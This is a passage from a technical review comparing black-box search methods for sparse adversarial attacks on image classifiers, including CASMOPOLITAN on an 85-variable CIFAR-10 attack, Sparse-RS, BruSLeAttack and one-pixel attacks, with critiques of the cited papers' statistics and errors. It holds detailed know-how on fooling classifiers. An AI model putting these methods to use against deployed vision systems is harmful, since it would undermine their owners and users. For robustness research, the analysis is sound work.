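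The tensor-train attack outperformed three popular baselines on seven ImageNet classifiers, with a budget of 10,000 queries. It uses a substitute classifier, rather than the optimiser, to choose the 5,000 pixels that matter most for the image's class. This pixel selection may account for part of the lead, so the result is weaker evidence for the tensor train itself than it appears.

### The models side by side

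In the table, "native" means that the method needs no rounding, renumbering or discretising of the variables.

| Model | Native variables | Interactions | Source of uncertainty or exploration | Computing cost as queries accumulate | Tested on an image attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process with a mixed kernel (CoCaBO, CASMOPOLITAN) | Continuous, categorical | All variables | Variance of the prediction | Cubic for an exact fit; CASMOPOLITAN starts a new data set at each restart | Yes, CASMOPOLITAN |
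| Rectified linear units (MVRSM) | Continuous, integer | All variables, through the mixed units | Random changes to each candidate | Constant per query | Yes, but not in its own paper |
| Random forest (SMAC) | Continuous, integer, categorical, conditional | Yes, through successive splits | Disagreement among trees, plus random points | No clear slowdown in tests of up to 2,000 queries | Listed as a baseline; no result discussed |
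| Parzen estimator (TPE) | Continuous, integer, categorical, conditional | None between separately scored variables | Random draws from the good density | Rises with the number of queries | Listed as a baseline; no result discussed |
| Local polynomial (BOBYQA-based attack) | Continuous | None in the linear version used | None; a trust region limits each step | Roughly constant, since each model covers only 50 values | Yes |
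| Tensor train (PROTES) | Discrete | Yes, limited by the rank | Random draws from the learned distribution | Constant per query | Yes, with pixels chosen by a substitute classifier |

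## Which surrogate model did best on the same 85-variable attack?

*Think Global and Act Local* tested eight search methods on the same mixed attack, which has 85 variables and a budget of 250 queries. CASMOPOLITAN, which models all the variables with one Gaussian process, had the highest success rate. The ranking is useful because direct comparisons on mixed image attacks are rare, but some odd features of the attack affect what the ranking means.

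### Building the 85 variables

The problem adapts the low-resolution attack of Ru, Cobb and colleagues, which Ru (2022) also describes in *Bayesian Optimisation for Automated Machine Learning*. That dense attack has one continuous variable for each of the 588 cells of a reduced 14 × 14 × 3 image, which the attacker enlarges to CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 × 3.

The mixed version changes only one cell in each row of each colour. With 14 rows and three colours, that makes 42 cells, and the attacker has to choose:

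- 42 positions, each a column from 0 to 13
- one upsampling method, which can be nearest-neighbour, bilinear or bicubic
- 42 continuous amounts, scaled to lie between −1 and 1

Number the 42 rows (14 per colour) with $i$ and the columns with $j$. If $h_i$ is the chosen column in row $i$, $v_i$ the amount and $\epsilon$ the perturbation limit, the new image is

$$x_{adv} = x + U_{h_{43}}(\tilde\delta), \qquad \tilde\delta_{ij} = \begin{cases} \epsilon\, v_i & \text{if } j = h_i, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

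where $U_{h_{43}}$ enlarges the perturbation with the chosen upsampling method. For example, if a red row has $h_i = 9$ and $v_i = 0.5$, the red value in column 9 of that row rises by half the limit, and the other 13 red values in the row stay as they were.

There are $14^{42} \times 3$ discrete configurations, or about $4 \times 10^{48}$. One-hot encoding replaces each position with 14 variables and the upsampling method with three, so the total becomes 42 × 14 + 3 + 42 = 633, about two and a half times the number of queries allowed. (Slides for *Think Global and Act Local* describe 43 categorical variables with 15 options each and 43 amounts, which would make 86. The paper's text and its list of test problems both give 85.)

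Because every row has its own position variable, each set of positions can be encoded in only one way, unlike in a list of pixel coordinates. However, the attacker can't put two changes in the same row of a colour channel. Without this limit, the 42 changes could occupy about $3 \times 10^{64}$ different sets of positions among the 588 cells.

The positions and amounts interact strongly. Each amount belongs to a row, so when the attacker moves that row's change from column 3 to column 9, the amount stays the same. If the attack requires a higher value in column 3 and a lower one in column 9, an increase that helped in column 3 will hurt the attack in column 9.

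Even if the upsampling method were fixed and the loss were exactly linear, a budget of 250 queries couldn't determine all 588 unknown slopes, one for each cell. The attacker has to find enough good cells without learning about the rest. The 20 random queries that start each attack provide little information, because on average about 134 cells stay unchanged in all 20.

The experiment treats the columns as unordered categories. The paper's kernel for ordered variables could save some queries because it builds in the assumption that neighbouring columns have similar effects.

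### The final image is less sparse than it sounds

Nearest-neighbour upsampling enlarges each changed cell into a block two or three pixels wide and two or three high, because 32 isn't a multiple of 14. The average block covers $(32/14)^2 \approx 5.2$ pixels, so 42 cells change about 220 of the 3,072 values in the full image. The exact number depends on the columns chosen and lies between 192 and 288.

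The other two methods blend neighbouring cells, which spreads the changes further. The table gives approximate averages for randomly chosen columns and non-zero amounts, using standard versions of each method.

| Upsampling method | Values changed, out of 3,072 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 220 | 7% |
| Bilinear | 770 | 25% |
| Bicubic | 2,090 | 68% |

Many of the bicubic changes are tiny and would disappear when the image is rounded to whole colour levels. Still, the upsampling method largely determines how sparse the attack is, and the optimiser can choose any available method because the sparsity limit applies only to the reduced image.

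The limit on the size of each change also applies only to the reduced image. Nearest-neighbour and bilinear upsampling can't produce a value larger than those they start from, but bicubic upsampling can. If four neighbouring rows change the same column by $-\epsilon$, $+\epsilon$, $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$, a pixel between the middle two can change by about $1.25\epsilon$. The program may clip such values, though the paper's formulation doesn't include that step. The paper gives no value for $\epsilon$, but Ru's dense CIFAR-10 attacks used 0.05.

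The sparsity of an attack is usually measured by how many pixels it changes rather than how many colour values, and by that measure this attack is even less sparse. The three colours usually change in different places, so nearest-neighbour upsampling alters about 204 of the 1,024 pixels. *Think Global and Act Local* argues that sparse attacks are more practical because an attacker could alter parts of a printed image. That argument applies better to a patch than to this attack, which makes small changes to single colours in every row of the picture.

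The sparsity does make the attack harder. For a given upsampling method, the dense attack can reproduce any sparse perturbation by setting the other 546 cells to zero, so the best dense attack is always at least as good. For a rough estimate of the difference, suppose the loss is linear and the slopes of the 588 cells are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. The best sparse attack then achieves only about 18% of the improvement that the best dense attack achieves with the same limit. It still does about 2.5 times as well as an attack that picks its columns at random but uses the best amounts, so a surrogate model gains a lot by finding good columns. Real slopes aren't independent, so the actual figures will differ.

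### The stated success test can be wrong

*Think Global and Act Local* correctly states the goal of these targeted attacks, which is to make the target class score highest. But the quantity it maximises compares the target only with the true class:

$$J = \log p_t - \log p_y,$$

where $p_t$ is the target's probability and $p_y$ the true class's. (The paper calls this quantity $f$, a letter already taken here by the classifier.) The paper says that the attack succeeds if and only if $J$ is above zero. This is wrong with more than two classes, because a third class can beat both.

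The attacker wanted the four-pixel classifier to label the image fox. The classifier scored the first attempt 1.5 for cat (the true class), 1.7 for fox and 1.9 for dog, so $J$ was +0.2, yet the label was dog.

The paper says that it takes its objective from the earlier dense attack, but the version in Ru is different. It compares the target's probability with the sum of all the others:

$$J_{sum} = \log p_t - \log \sum_{k \neq t} p_k.$$

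This is above zero exactly when the target's probability exceeds one half, which guarantees the right label but is stricter than necessary. Three invented cases show how the two tests can disagree with the label.

| True class | Target | Third class | Label | $J$ | $J_{sum}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.38 | Third class | +0.06 | −0.75 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Target | +0.29 | −0.41 |
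| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | Target | +1.10 | +0.41 |

If the program stopped whenever $J$ rose above zero, some of the reported successes gave the image a wrong label other than the target. The program may also have checked the label, since the paper says that the target must score highest. The same test applied to all eight methods, so an error in it would probably inflate every success rate more than it would change the ranking.

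Even with a correct check, $J$ is a poor measure of the attack's progress. An attacker can raise it by lowering the true class's probability while a third class takes most of the probability. If the target has a probability of 0.002 and the true class 0.001, $J$ is +0.69, although the attack is far from succeeding.

### The results

The target classifier was a small convolutional network with about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The experimenters took 50 images that it classified correctly and attacked each one nine times, once for every wrong class, for 450 attacks in total. Each attack ran once and stopped at success or after 250 queries. The experiment compared CASMOPOLITAN with TuRBO, MVRSM, CoCaBO, SMAC, TPE, random search and ordinary Bayesian optimisation with one-hot encoding.

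CASMOPOLITAN did best. Its closest rivals were TuRBO and MVRSM, according to the paper. The paper plots the success rates against the number of queries but doesn't state them in the text. The plot's scale is marked from 10% to 40%, so even CASMOPOLITAN must have failed in more than half of its attacks.

Ru's dense attack with an additive Gaussian process did much better on the same kind of network, also with 50 images and nine targets per image. It had an 87% success rate and a median of 154 queries, so at least 43% of all its attacks had succeeded by query 154, almost 100 queries before the sparse attack's limit. The images and perturbation limits may have differed, so this isn't a fair comparison of the algorithms, but it does fit the expectation that changing 42 cells is harder than changing 588.

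The paper gives exact counts for just one image, which the experimenters chose from the 50. CASMOPOLITAN succeeded against six of the nine target classes, TuRBO against three and MVRSM against one. CASMOPOLITAN also came closer to success in the attacks that failed.

Nine attacks are too few to establish a difference between CASMOPOLITAN and TuRBO. If the two were equally good, a gap of at least three successes would occur by chance about a third of the time (p = 0.35 in Fisher's exact test). The gap between CASMOPOLITAN and MVRSM is more convincing (p = 0.05), although choosing the image after the experiment weakens any such test. The image was also unusually favourable, since CASMOPOLITAN's 67% success rate on it is well above its rate over all 50 images.

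The full set of 450 attacks is much better evidence, but its precision is unclear. Some images are easier to attack than others whatever the target, so the attacks aren't independent. At a success rate of 40%, the standard error would be 2.3 percentage points if they were independent, and 6.9 points if all nine attacks on each image succeeded or failed together, which would leave only 50 independent observations. The true figure is in between. All methods attacked the same images, so an image-by-image comparison could be more precise, but the paper doesn't report one. The attacks also weren't repeated with different random starting points, so the results don't show how much luck affected each method.

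### Running times

CASMOPOLITAN was the slowest of the three leading methods. MVRSM took about 45 minutes per image on average, counting both successful and failed attacks. TuRBO took roughly 1.6 times as long and CASMOPOLITAN 2.0 times. The figures are rough because the programs ran on a shared server, whose speed depended on other users' activity.

"An image" could mean one attack with one target class or all nine attacks on the same picture. The overhead, which is the attacker's own computing time per query, depends heavily on which is meant. The last two columns of the table assume that every attack uses all 250 queries. Attacks that succeed early use fewer, so the true times per query would be somewhat higher.

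| Method | Successes on the selected image | Minutes per "image" | Seconds per query, if one attack | Seconds per query, if nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASMOPOLITAN | 6 of 9 | 90 | 22 | 2.4 |
| TuRBO | 3 of 9 | 72 | 17 | 1.9 |
| MVRSM | 1 of 9 | 45 | 11 | 1.2 |

Other timings in the paper suggest, but don't prove, that the reported time is for one attack. On a problem with 25 binary variables, CASMOPOLITAN took 2,350 seconds for 150 evaluations, or about 16 seconds each, including the time to run the simulation. Another problem with 25 variables took less than half as long per trial. If the reported time is for one attack, CASMOPOLITAN's 450 attacks took about 28 days of computing time, which may be why each ran only once.

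On either reading, the overhead is far longer than a small network needs to classify one image. The paper justifies this overhead on the grounds that queries, not computing time, are scarce in such attacks. That is reasonable when queries are strictly limited, but a tester who owns the classifier might prefer to use the time for more queries. MVRSM's computing time per query doesn't grow, so it could have made about 500 queries in the time CASMOPOLITAN took for 250. The experiment doesn't show which method would then have succeeded more often.

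TuRBO is slower than MVRSM but faster than CASMOPOLITAN. The paper attributes its speed advantage over CASMOPOLITAN to more frequent restarts. After a restart, the Gaussian process has fewer data points and is quicker to fit.

### Why did CASMOPOLITAN win?

The experiment compares complete algorithms, so it can't show how much of the result comes from the surrogate model. MVRSM, for instance, differs from CASMOPOLITAN in its model, how it explores and how it encodes the categories, and any of these differences could explain its poor result on the selected image.

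Among the methods that use Gaussian processes, a trust region evidently helped. TuRBO, which is ordinary Bayesian optimisation with one-hot encoding plus a trust region, was one of the three strongest methods tested, while the version without a trust region was not. CoCaBO, which has a kernel for categories but no trust region, also fell behind, as it did on the problem with 50 binary variables.

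The remaining gap between TuRBO and CASMOPOLITAN is the best evidence that handling categories directly also helps. But CASMOPOLITAN also uses a different restart rule and changes three of TuRBO's default settings, which control when and how fast the trust region shrinks. The TuRBO program came from an optimisation competition's starter kit, which had added the one-hot encoding.

The paper's ablations, which added CASMOPOLITAN's parts one at a time, used four other problems. Two, with 25 and 80 variables, involve choosing pesticides at successive stages. The other two, with 53 and 200 variables, are standard mathematical test functions whose discrete variables have only two options each. Unlike the attack, none of the four has positions with 14 options each, or amounts whose meaning changes with the position. The gains on these problems make it no more than plausible that both the kernel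 and the trust region helped in the attack.

CASMOPOLITAN's trust region may have ruled out little in such a short attack. It shrinks after 40 failures in a row, so it could shrink at most five times in the 230 queries after the random start. In two of the paper's other problems, the initial region contained every combination that differed from the best one in up to 80% of the categorical variables. At that proportion, the attack's initial region would allow 34 of its 43 categorical variables to change. The step-by-step search for each new query also starts at the best attack so far, which would keep it nearby even in a large region. An ablation on the attack itself could have separated the effect of the trust region from that of the search's starting point.

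### How far the result reaches

The target was a single small network, and other networks may respond differently to sparse changes. Cheng and colleagues tested their continuous attack more broadly, on three larger CIFAR-10 classifiers and all 10,000 test images.

The paper compares CASMOPOLITAN only with other general-purpose optimisers. It cites *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) as a reason to include random search, but doesn't test the specialised sparse attack from that work. The ranking therefore shows which of eight general methods did best on this problem, but not whether any of them is a good way to attack an image.

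The experiment also doesn't test whether the continuous variables are worth including. An attacker could allow only $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$, as the Parsimonious attack does. Each row would then have 28 options (14 columns and two signs), and the whole attack would need only 43 categorical variables. Running CASMOPOLITAN on both versions would show whether intermediate amounts help enough to justify the 42 extra variables.

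### Later use of the problem

The 85-variable attack doesn't seem to have become a standard benchmark. Ru helped set it up and co-authored *Think Global and Act Local*, but left it out of the thesis, which covers CASMOPOLITAN with three of the paper's other mixed problems.

In *Mixed-Variable Black-Box Optimisation Using Value Proposal Trees*, Zuo, Nguyen and colleagues compared their method, VPT, with CASMOPOLITAN on six problems, none of which was an image attack. VPT draws 1,000 candidates and fits an ensemble of decision trees to their acquisition values. It uses the trees to group similar candidates, selects the group with the best average score, and optimises the continuous variables of each candidate in that group. The best resulting candidate becomes the next query.

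VPT did better than CASMOPOLITAN on all six problems. Zuo and colleagues argue that a local trust region can trap the search in a poor area. On a problem with two categorical variables, they found that CASMOPOLITAN concentrated on a few combinations and largely missed the best one, while VPT's candidates covered every combination throughout the search.

This warning is reasonable for small problems but may not apply to the attack. As a baseline, Zuo and colleagues ran a separate, full search for every combination of categories in each of their problems, which is possible only when there are few combinations (one problem had 60). The attack has $4 \times 10^{48}$ combinations, which no set of 1,000 candidates can cover. VPT itself draws its candidates from a region around the best point so far, and its advantage on the attack remains untested.

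More recent papers that compare optimisers on image attacks use continuous problems. Zarzecki and Arabas let every pixel change and propose the attack as a benchmark for global optimisation, because their local searches showed that the loss has many separate optima. Suwandi and Yin also search over continuous changes at every pixel position, and include TuRBO but not CASMOPOLITAN or MVRSM. Both problems leave out the discrete decisions that CASMOPOLITAN and MVRSM were built to handle.

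## How well does search work without a surrogate model?

Search without a surrogate model is very effective for sparse attacks when the attacker has thousands of queries, and many images need fewer than 100. The best-known method, Sparse-RS, replaces a few pixels at random, keeps the change if the attack loss falls, and otherwise undoes it. It never predicts the loss of an untried candidate, so it adds almost no overhead. The comparison on the 85-variable attack didn't include Sparse-RS, so it's unclear how it would compare with CASMOPOLITAN with only 250 queries.

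### Swapping pixels and keeping improvements

Croce and colleagues designed Sparse-RS for attacks that may change up to $k$ pixels by any amount. It uses local search to choose which pixels to change and which colours to give them.

1. Choose $k$ pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour, with red, green and blue each set to 0 or 1. There are eight such colours, including black, white and pure red.
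2. Swap some of these pixels for others. The new pixels get random extreme colours, the old ones return to their original colours, and the rest stay as they are.
3. Query the classifier. Keep the swap if the loss has fallen, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

Suppose the attacker of the four-pixel classifier may set one pixel to any value. The first random choice sets the first pixel to 0, which raises the margin from 0.40 to 0.60. The second sets the second pixel to 1 instead. This gives a margin of 1.20, so the attacker goes back to the first choice. The third sets the fourth pixel to 0 instead, which lowers the margin to −0.50, and the attack succeeds.

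The search swaps fewer pixels over time, much as gradient methods take smaller steps near the end. With 50 pixels and a budget of 10,000 queries, an untargeted ImageNet attack starts by swapping seven or eight pixels at a time, then swaps four after 50 queries, two after 1,000 and one after 4,000.

Sparse-RS drops the continuous part of the problem, as the Parsimonious attack does when it allows only changes of $\pm\epsilon$. Sparse-RS sets each colour channel of a changed pixel to its minimum or maximum value, because a sparse attack has no other limit on the size of each change.

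Croce and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with a budget of 10,000 queries for each untargeted attack and 100,000 for each targeted one. In the table, a failed attack counts as having used its full budget.

| Attack | Classifier | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 50 pixels | VGG-16 | 97.6% | 737 | 88 |
| Untargeted, 50 pixels | ResNet-50 | 94.6% | 1,176 | 150 |
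| Untargeted, 150 pixels | VGG-16 | 100% | 171 | 25 |
| Untargeted, 150 pixels | ResNet-50 | 100% | 359 | 49 |
| Targeted, 150 pixels | VGG-16 | 98.2% | 9,895 | 4,914 |
| Targeted, 150 pixels | ResNet-50 | 95.6% | 14,470 | 6,960 |

With 50 pixels, about 0.1% of the image, the best competing black-box method in this test, a sparse version of PGD with estimated gradients, succeeded on 49.1% and 38.0% of images. It almost always failed in the targeted attacks.

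Sparse-RS also beat white-box attacks, which was more surprising in 2022. By changing 50 pixels per image, it made VGG-16 misclassify 98.2% of all images, counting those the model already got wrong before the attack. Sparse PGD with exact gradients reached 87.0%. Croce and colleagues attribute the gap to the discrete choice of pixels, which continuous optimisation handles poorly. White-box attacks have since improved, and which type of attack does better now depends on the classifier.

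Sparse-RS also exposed weaknesses in two handwritten-digit classifiers whose gradients require too much computation to obtain. It produced error rates of 55% and 51%, compared with 31% and 23% for an earlier black-box attack that changed 12 pixels.

A version for patches searches over both position and contents. In untargeted attacks, every fifth query tests a new position and the other four test new contents, again in extreme colours. The patch can move up to three quarters of the image's width at first, but hardly moves by the end. Large moves probably help most early on, before the contents are tuned to one position. With a 20 × 20 pixel patch and 10,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 87.8% of images on VGG-16 and 79.5% on ResNet-50. A white-box patch attack reached 98.3% and 82.2%.

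### Why keeping improvements works

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) explains the success of such searches with an additive model. An image has $N$ pixels, of which $b$ are helpful, and the attacker changes $k$ pixels. Each helpful pixel changed lowers the margin by the same amount, and the attack succeeds once the changed pixels include $r$ helpful ones. The paper's example has $N = 1{,}024$, as in CIFAR-10, with $k = 20$, $b = 50$ and $r = 10$.

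Suppose the current set contains $j$ helpful pixels, and the attacker swaps one pixel at a time. A swap lowers the loss only if it removes an unhelpful pixel and adds a helpful one. The set has $k - j$ unhelpful pixels out of $k$, and $b - j$ of the $N - k$ pixels outside it are helpful. The chance of an improvement is therefore

$$p_j = \frac{k-j}{k}\cdot\frac{b-j}{N-k}.$$

The attacker rejects all other swaps, so the number of helpful pixels never falls. An event with probability $p_j$ takes $1/p_j$ attempts on average. Starting with no helpful pixels, the expected number of steps is

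$$\sum_{j=0}^{r-1}\frac{k(N-k)}{(k-j)(b-j)} = \sum_{j=0}^{9}\frac{20 \times 1{,}004}{(20-j)(50-j)} \approx 300.$$

The first helpful pixel takes about 20 steps and the tenth about 45, because fewer swaps can still help.

Now suppose the attacker accepts every swap, whatever happens to the loss, and has no other information about which pixels help. Each new set is then no better than a random draw. The chance that it contains ten helpful pixels is at most

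$$\binom{20}{10}\left(\frac{50}{1{,}024}\right)^{10} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-8},$$

or one success in about $7 \times 10^7$ steps. (The exact chance is lower still, about one in 250 million.) An attacker who keeps improvements needs to find only one more helpful pixel at a time, while this one needs ten at once.

Ordinary random search, which draws each candidate without using earlier results, is just as unlikely to succeed. GRAPE outperformed it, but outperforming such a poor baseline is weak evidence that a surrogate model helps.

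The additive model is optimistic because it assumes that each changed pixel already has its best colour. If a helpful pixel worked with only one of the eight extreme colours, the search would take about 2,400 steps instead of 300. The model also has no dead ends, whereas a real search can reach a set of pixels that no single swap improves.

Its main assumption fits the measurements well. The paper compared the effect of swapping one pixel for another with the separate effects of removing the first and adding the second. Across 17 classifiers, the correlation between the swap's effect and the sum of the two separate effects was between 0.95 and 1.00. These measurements cover only single swaps at points the search visits, so they don't show that the effects of many pixels add up.

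Croce and colleagues derived an earlier form of the sum for a linear classifier with binary inputs. Their version gives the number of steps needed to fill all $k$ places with pixels from the best $m$. For 50 places among the 50,176 pixels of an ImageNet image, that is about 2,300 steps if any pixel in the best 5,000 will do. Random swaps are efficient only because an attack can succeed with good pixels instead of exactly the best 50, which would take about 4.1 million steps to find, far more than the roughly 50,000 queries needed to measure every pixel once.

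The paper's own attack, described below, keeps a candidate only if it is an improvement, and an ablation supports this rule. When the attack accepted every candidate instead, it left 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points more CIFAR-10 images correctly classified, and 9.1 to 24.0 points more ImageNet images.

### Choosing a pixel's value is easier than choosing its location

The same paper measured how well the gradient predicts the effect of changing a pixel completely. To choose one of the eight extreme colours, an attacker needs only the three signs of the gradient at that pixel, which show whether to raise or lower red, green and blue. Choosing the best location requires comparing predicted effects across the whole image, and these predictions are unreliable for large changes.

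On nine CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to resist other kinds of attack, the colour suggested by the signs was the best of the eight in 26% to 36% of cases. On five ImageNet classifiers it was the best in 15% to 23% of cases, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Predictions about location were weak on CIFAR-10, where their rank correlation with the true benefit of adding a pixel was 0.11 to 0.28, and almost useless on ImageNet, where it was −0.17 to 0.12.

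These two measures aren't on the same scale, so a more direct comparison is how often a proposed swap lowers the loss. On 11 of the paper's 17 classifiers, using the gradient to choose colours raised this rate by a larger factor than using it to choose locations. But on two classifiers trained against sparse attacks, the gradient's choice of colour was worse than a random one.

A black-box attacker can't read the gradient's signs, but still has far fewer extreme colours to try than locations. Trying every extreme colour at one pixel takes eight queries, while trying one colour at every location in an ImageNet image takes 50,176.

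The paper uses these findings in a white-box attack called Gradient-guided Random Search. The attack uses the gradient to help sample pixels, sets their colours by the gradient's signs and keeps a swap only if the loss falls. According to the paper, it can't replace a black-box attack when gradients are unavailable.

Its results still give a rough idea of how much better-informed swaps help. The table shows the percentage of all images that were still correctly classified after 10,000 steps, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. Sparse PGD is a newer white-box method than the one Sparse-RS beat in 2022, and each Sparse PGD figure is for the better of its two versions.

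| Classifier and number of pixels | Sparse-RS | Sparse PGD | Gradient-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50, 50 pixels | 5.3% | 3.7% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, robust XCiT-S12, 50 pixels | 40.3% | 30.5% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10, robust ResNet-18 (Sehwag), 20 pixels | 9.2% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse attacks (sTRADES), 20 pixels | 61.4% | 80.5% | 58.0% |

Sparse-RS uses no gradient, yet it beat sparse PGD on two of these four classifiers. Its lead is largest on the last one, which was trained to resist sparse PGD. On the five ImageNet classifiers, with a budget of 50 pixels, gradient guidance improved on Sparse-RS by 1.8 to 13.9 points.

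A surrogate model fitted to past queries has to infer what the gradient gives directly, so it would probably gain less than this with 10,000 queries. It might gain more with a small budget, since gradient guidance helped more early in the search. On the nine robust CIFAR-10 classifiers, gradient-guided swaps lowered the loss 2.9 to 10.8 times as often as Sparse-RS swaps just before step 100, but only 2.1 to 4.6 times as often just before step 1,000.

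### BruSLeAttack: learning which pixels to choose

Sparse-RS draws new pixels uniformly, even if it has tried some of them many times without success. *BruSLeAttack* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024) uses the results of past queries to choose pixels, but doesn't build a model that predicts the loss. It first gives every pixel a random replacement colour and keeps these colours fixed. The attacker then only has to choose which $k$ pixels to replace, which turns the mixed problem into a search over masks.

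The attack keeps a probability distribution over the pixels. After each query, it updates the distribution according to whether the loss improved, then uses it to draw the next set of pixels. This is Bayesian in the sense that a prior belief about each pixel changes as evidence arrives, but the attack uses no Gaussian process or acquisition function.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose pixels A and B have each been part of four attempted changes, and the loss improved three times with A and once with B. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record gives A a score of 4/6 and B a score of 2/6, so the attacker draws A twice as often as B. The imaginary results keep a pixel from being ruled out after one bad attempt.

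If a query changes several pixels at once, each is scored on the same result, so a good pixel can get a low score, as with CoCaBO's bandits. These errors average out over thousands of queries, but 250 queries would leave most pixels untested.

Fixing the colours also leaves some helpful pixels with a colour that doesn't work. Under the additive model, if half of the eight colours work at each helpful pixel, about 25 of the 50 get a useful colour. A search that draws pixels uniformly would then take about 690 steps on average, compared with 600 if it drew a new colour each time. If only one colour in eight works, about six useful pixels remain, and an attack that needs ten will usually fail. Fixing the colours therefore helps only if learning which pixels matter makes up for this loss.

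BruSLeAttack seems to work well in practice without a surrogate model. Vo and colleagues report that it has a higher success rate than Sparse-RS on ImageNet for budgets of up to 10,000 queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper on a defence that alters the classifier's scores, calls it the state of the art among sparse score-based attacks and uses it to test defences. Wang and colleagues also chose it as the sparse attack to compare with GreedyPixel. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* leaves it out, so it is unclear how it compares with the newest white-box attacks.

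### One-pixel attacks

Su, Vargas and Sakurai introduced the one-pixel attack, which changes a single pixel. It searches for the pixel's position and colour using differential evolution, the population method that Botocan and colleagues also used.

Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, tried another population method on the same problem. They let each coordinate take any value from 0 to 1 and round down to a pixel. Each of the $n$ candidates $z_i$ has a loss $F(z_i)$, and the population has a weighted average, called the consensus point:

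$$c = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^n z_i\, e^{-\alpha F(z_i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\alpha F(z_i)}}.$$

Candidates with lower losses get more weight, and a larger $\alpha$ strengthens this preference. In each round, the candidates move towards the consensus point, with random noise added. The noise is larger for candidates further from that point, so the population explores widely at first and less as the candidates converge.

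Averaging makes less sense for positions than for colours. Suppose one candidate pixel has a horizontal coordinate of 0.1 and a loss of 0.2, and another has a coordinate of 0.9 and a loss of 0.5. With $\alpha = 10$, the consensus coordinate is about 0.14. In an image 224 pixels wide, the better candidate is in column 22 and the consensus point is in column 30. Neither loss is evidence that changing a pixel in column 30 helps. A much larger $\alpha$ would put the consensus point almost exactly on the better candidate.

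The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet images. They allowed up to 10,000 queries for Inception v3 and VGG-16, and up to 40,000 for AlexNet, an older classifier. The median query counts include only successful attacks.

| Method | Inception v3: success / median | VGG-16: success / median | AlexNet: success / median |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 2.5% / 1,225 | 3.1% / 1,021 | 1.7% / 52 |
| One candidate, keeping improvements | 4.3% / 28 | 4.8% / 24 | 5.9% / 18 |
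| Differential evolution | 7.1% / 503 | 11.1% / 386 | 15.4% / 785 |
| Consensus-based optimisation | 7.5% / 260 | 11.0% / 285 | 15.0% / 310 |

(Su, Vargas and Sakurai had originally reported 16.04% on AlexNet, close to the 15.4% in this re-run.)

The two population methods succeed on almost the same number of images, never differing by more than four. Consensus-based optimisation has lower median query counts, but the two methods' mean query counts over all images, including failures, are nearly the same because most attacks used the whole query budget.

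NES probably did badly because its noise was too small for the coordinates. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.001, or about 0.2 pixels, so a query rarely tested a different pixel and the estimated gradient contained little information about where to move.

The single-candidate method keeps only improvements, like Sparse-RS, but it succeeded much less often than the population methods. A possible explanation from the additive model is that if a single pixel has to change the classification by itself, the search can't collect helpful pixels one by one, so keeping improvements has no advantage over guessing. This search also moved mostly from its current position, and its low medians show that it usually succeeded early or not at all.

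For one-pixel attacks, an attacker could also try every candidate. Roith and colleagues point out that eight extreme colours at each position give $8 \times 224^2$, or about 401,000, candidates on ImageNet, so a search that uses more queries than that has no value. CIFAR-10 has only 8,192 candidates, so an attacker with 10,000 queries can test them all and learn whether any extreme colour works.

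Roith and colleagues also found that the choice of moves can matter more than the optimiser. They first used consensus-based optimisation to search over continuous sizes and positions for 50 coloured squares, and the attack failed on 20.9% of images on Inception v3. They then kept the optimiser but changed each candidate by adding random squares directly to the image, as Square Attack does. The failure rate fell to 1.2%, compared with 0.3% for Square Attack itself. The second version also used a smaller population and different settings, so the moves may not explain the whole gain.

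### Making the changes smaller as well

An attack that uses extreme colours can leave bright dots on an image. Williams and Li, in *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2023), therefore try to reduce the number and size of the changes while searching for a wrong label. Their attack adds −1, 0 or 1 to each colour value of a chosen pixel and clips the result to the valid range, so the value becomes 0, stays the same or becomes 1. Adding 0 lets the search undo changes it doesn't need.

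The search compares two candidates by three rules:

- If only one of them fools the classifier, that one wins.
- If neither does, the one with the lower loss wins.
- If both do, the one with the smaller L2 size wins.

These rules clearly rank almost any two candidates, so the search never has to trade a lower loss against a smaller change. A conventional multi-objective comparison keeps candidates that are good on either measure. Using it instead reduced the success rate of targeted attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier from 83.3% to 8.4%. The population has only two members, and under this comparison one of them can be a candidate whose change to the image is tiny but useless.

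The method is nominally evolutionary but works much like Sparse-RS. Its crossover step mixes pixels from the two members, and its mutation step, adapted from Sparse-RS, swaps pixels at random. Williams and Li found that removing crossover made no difference.

Williams and Li compared their evolutionary method with a version of Sparse-RS adapted to use the same rules and the same three values. On ResNet-50, with up to 150 pixels and 5,000 queries, the evolutionary method succeeded on 97.58% of images and changed 131 pixels on average, while adapted Sparse-RS succeeded on 96.88% and changed 134. The gap in changed pixels was wider on a robust CIFAR-10 classifier, where the evolutionary method averaged 15 and adapted Sparse-RS 21, with nearly equal success rates. Williams and Li had tuned their own swap sizes on that classifier but kept the original settings for Sparse-RS, which may account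 for some of the difference.

Two of the results look wrong. For the robust classifiers, the table gives much higher success rates for targeted attacks than for untargeted ones (84.4% versus 44.2% on one of them), although every targeted success is also an untargeted one. The text fits the opposite labels, so the two halves of the table are probably swapped. The L2 sizes are also impossible. Changing 131 pixels by at most 1 in each colour gives an L2 size of at most about 20, but the paper reports 38.9. These may be squared values, which would leave the ranking of the methods much the same.

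### CatCMA with Margin: evolution with all three kinds of variable

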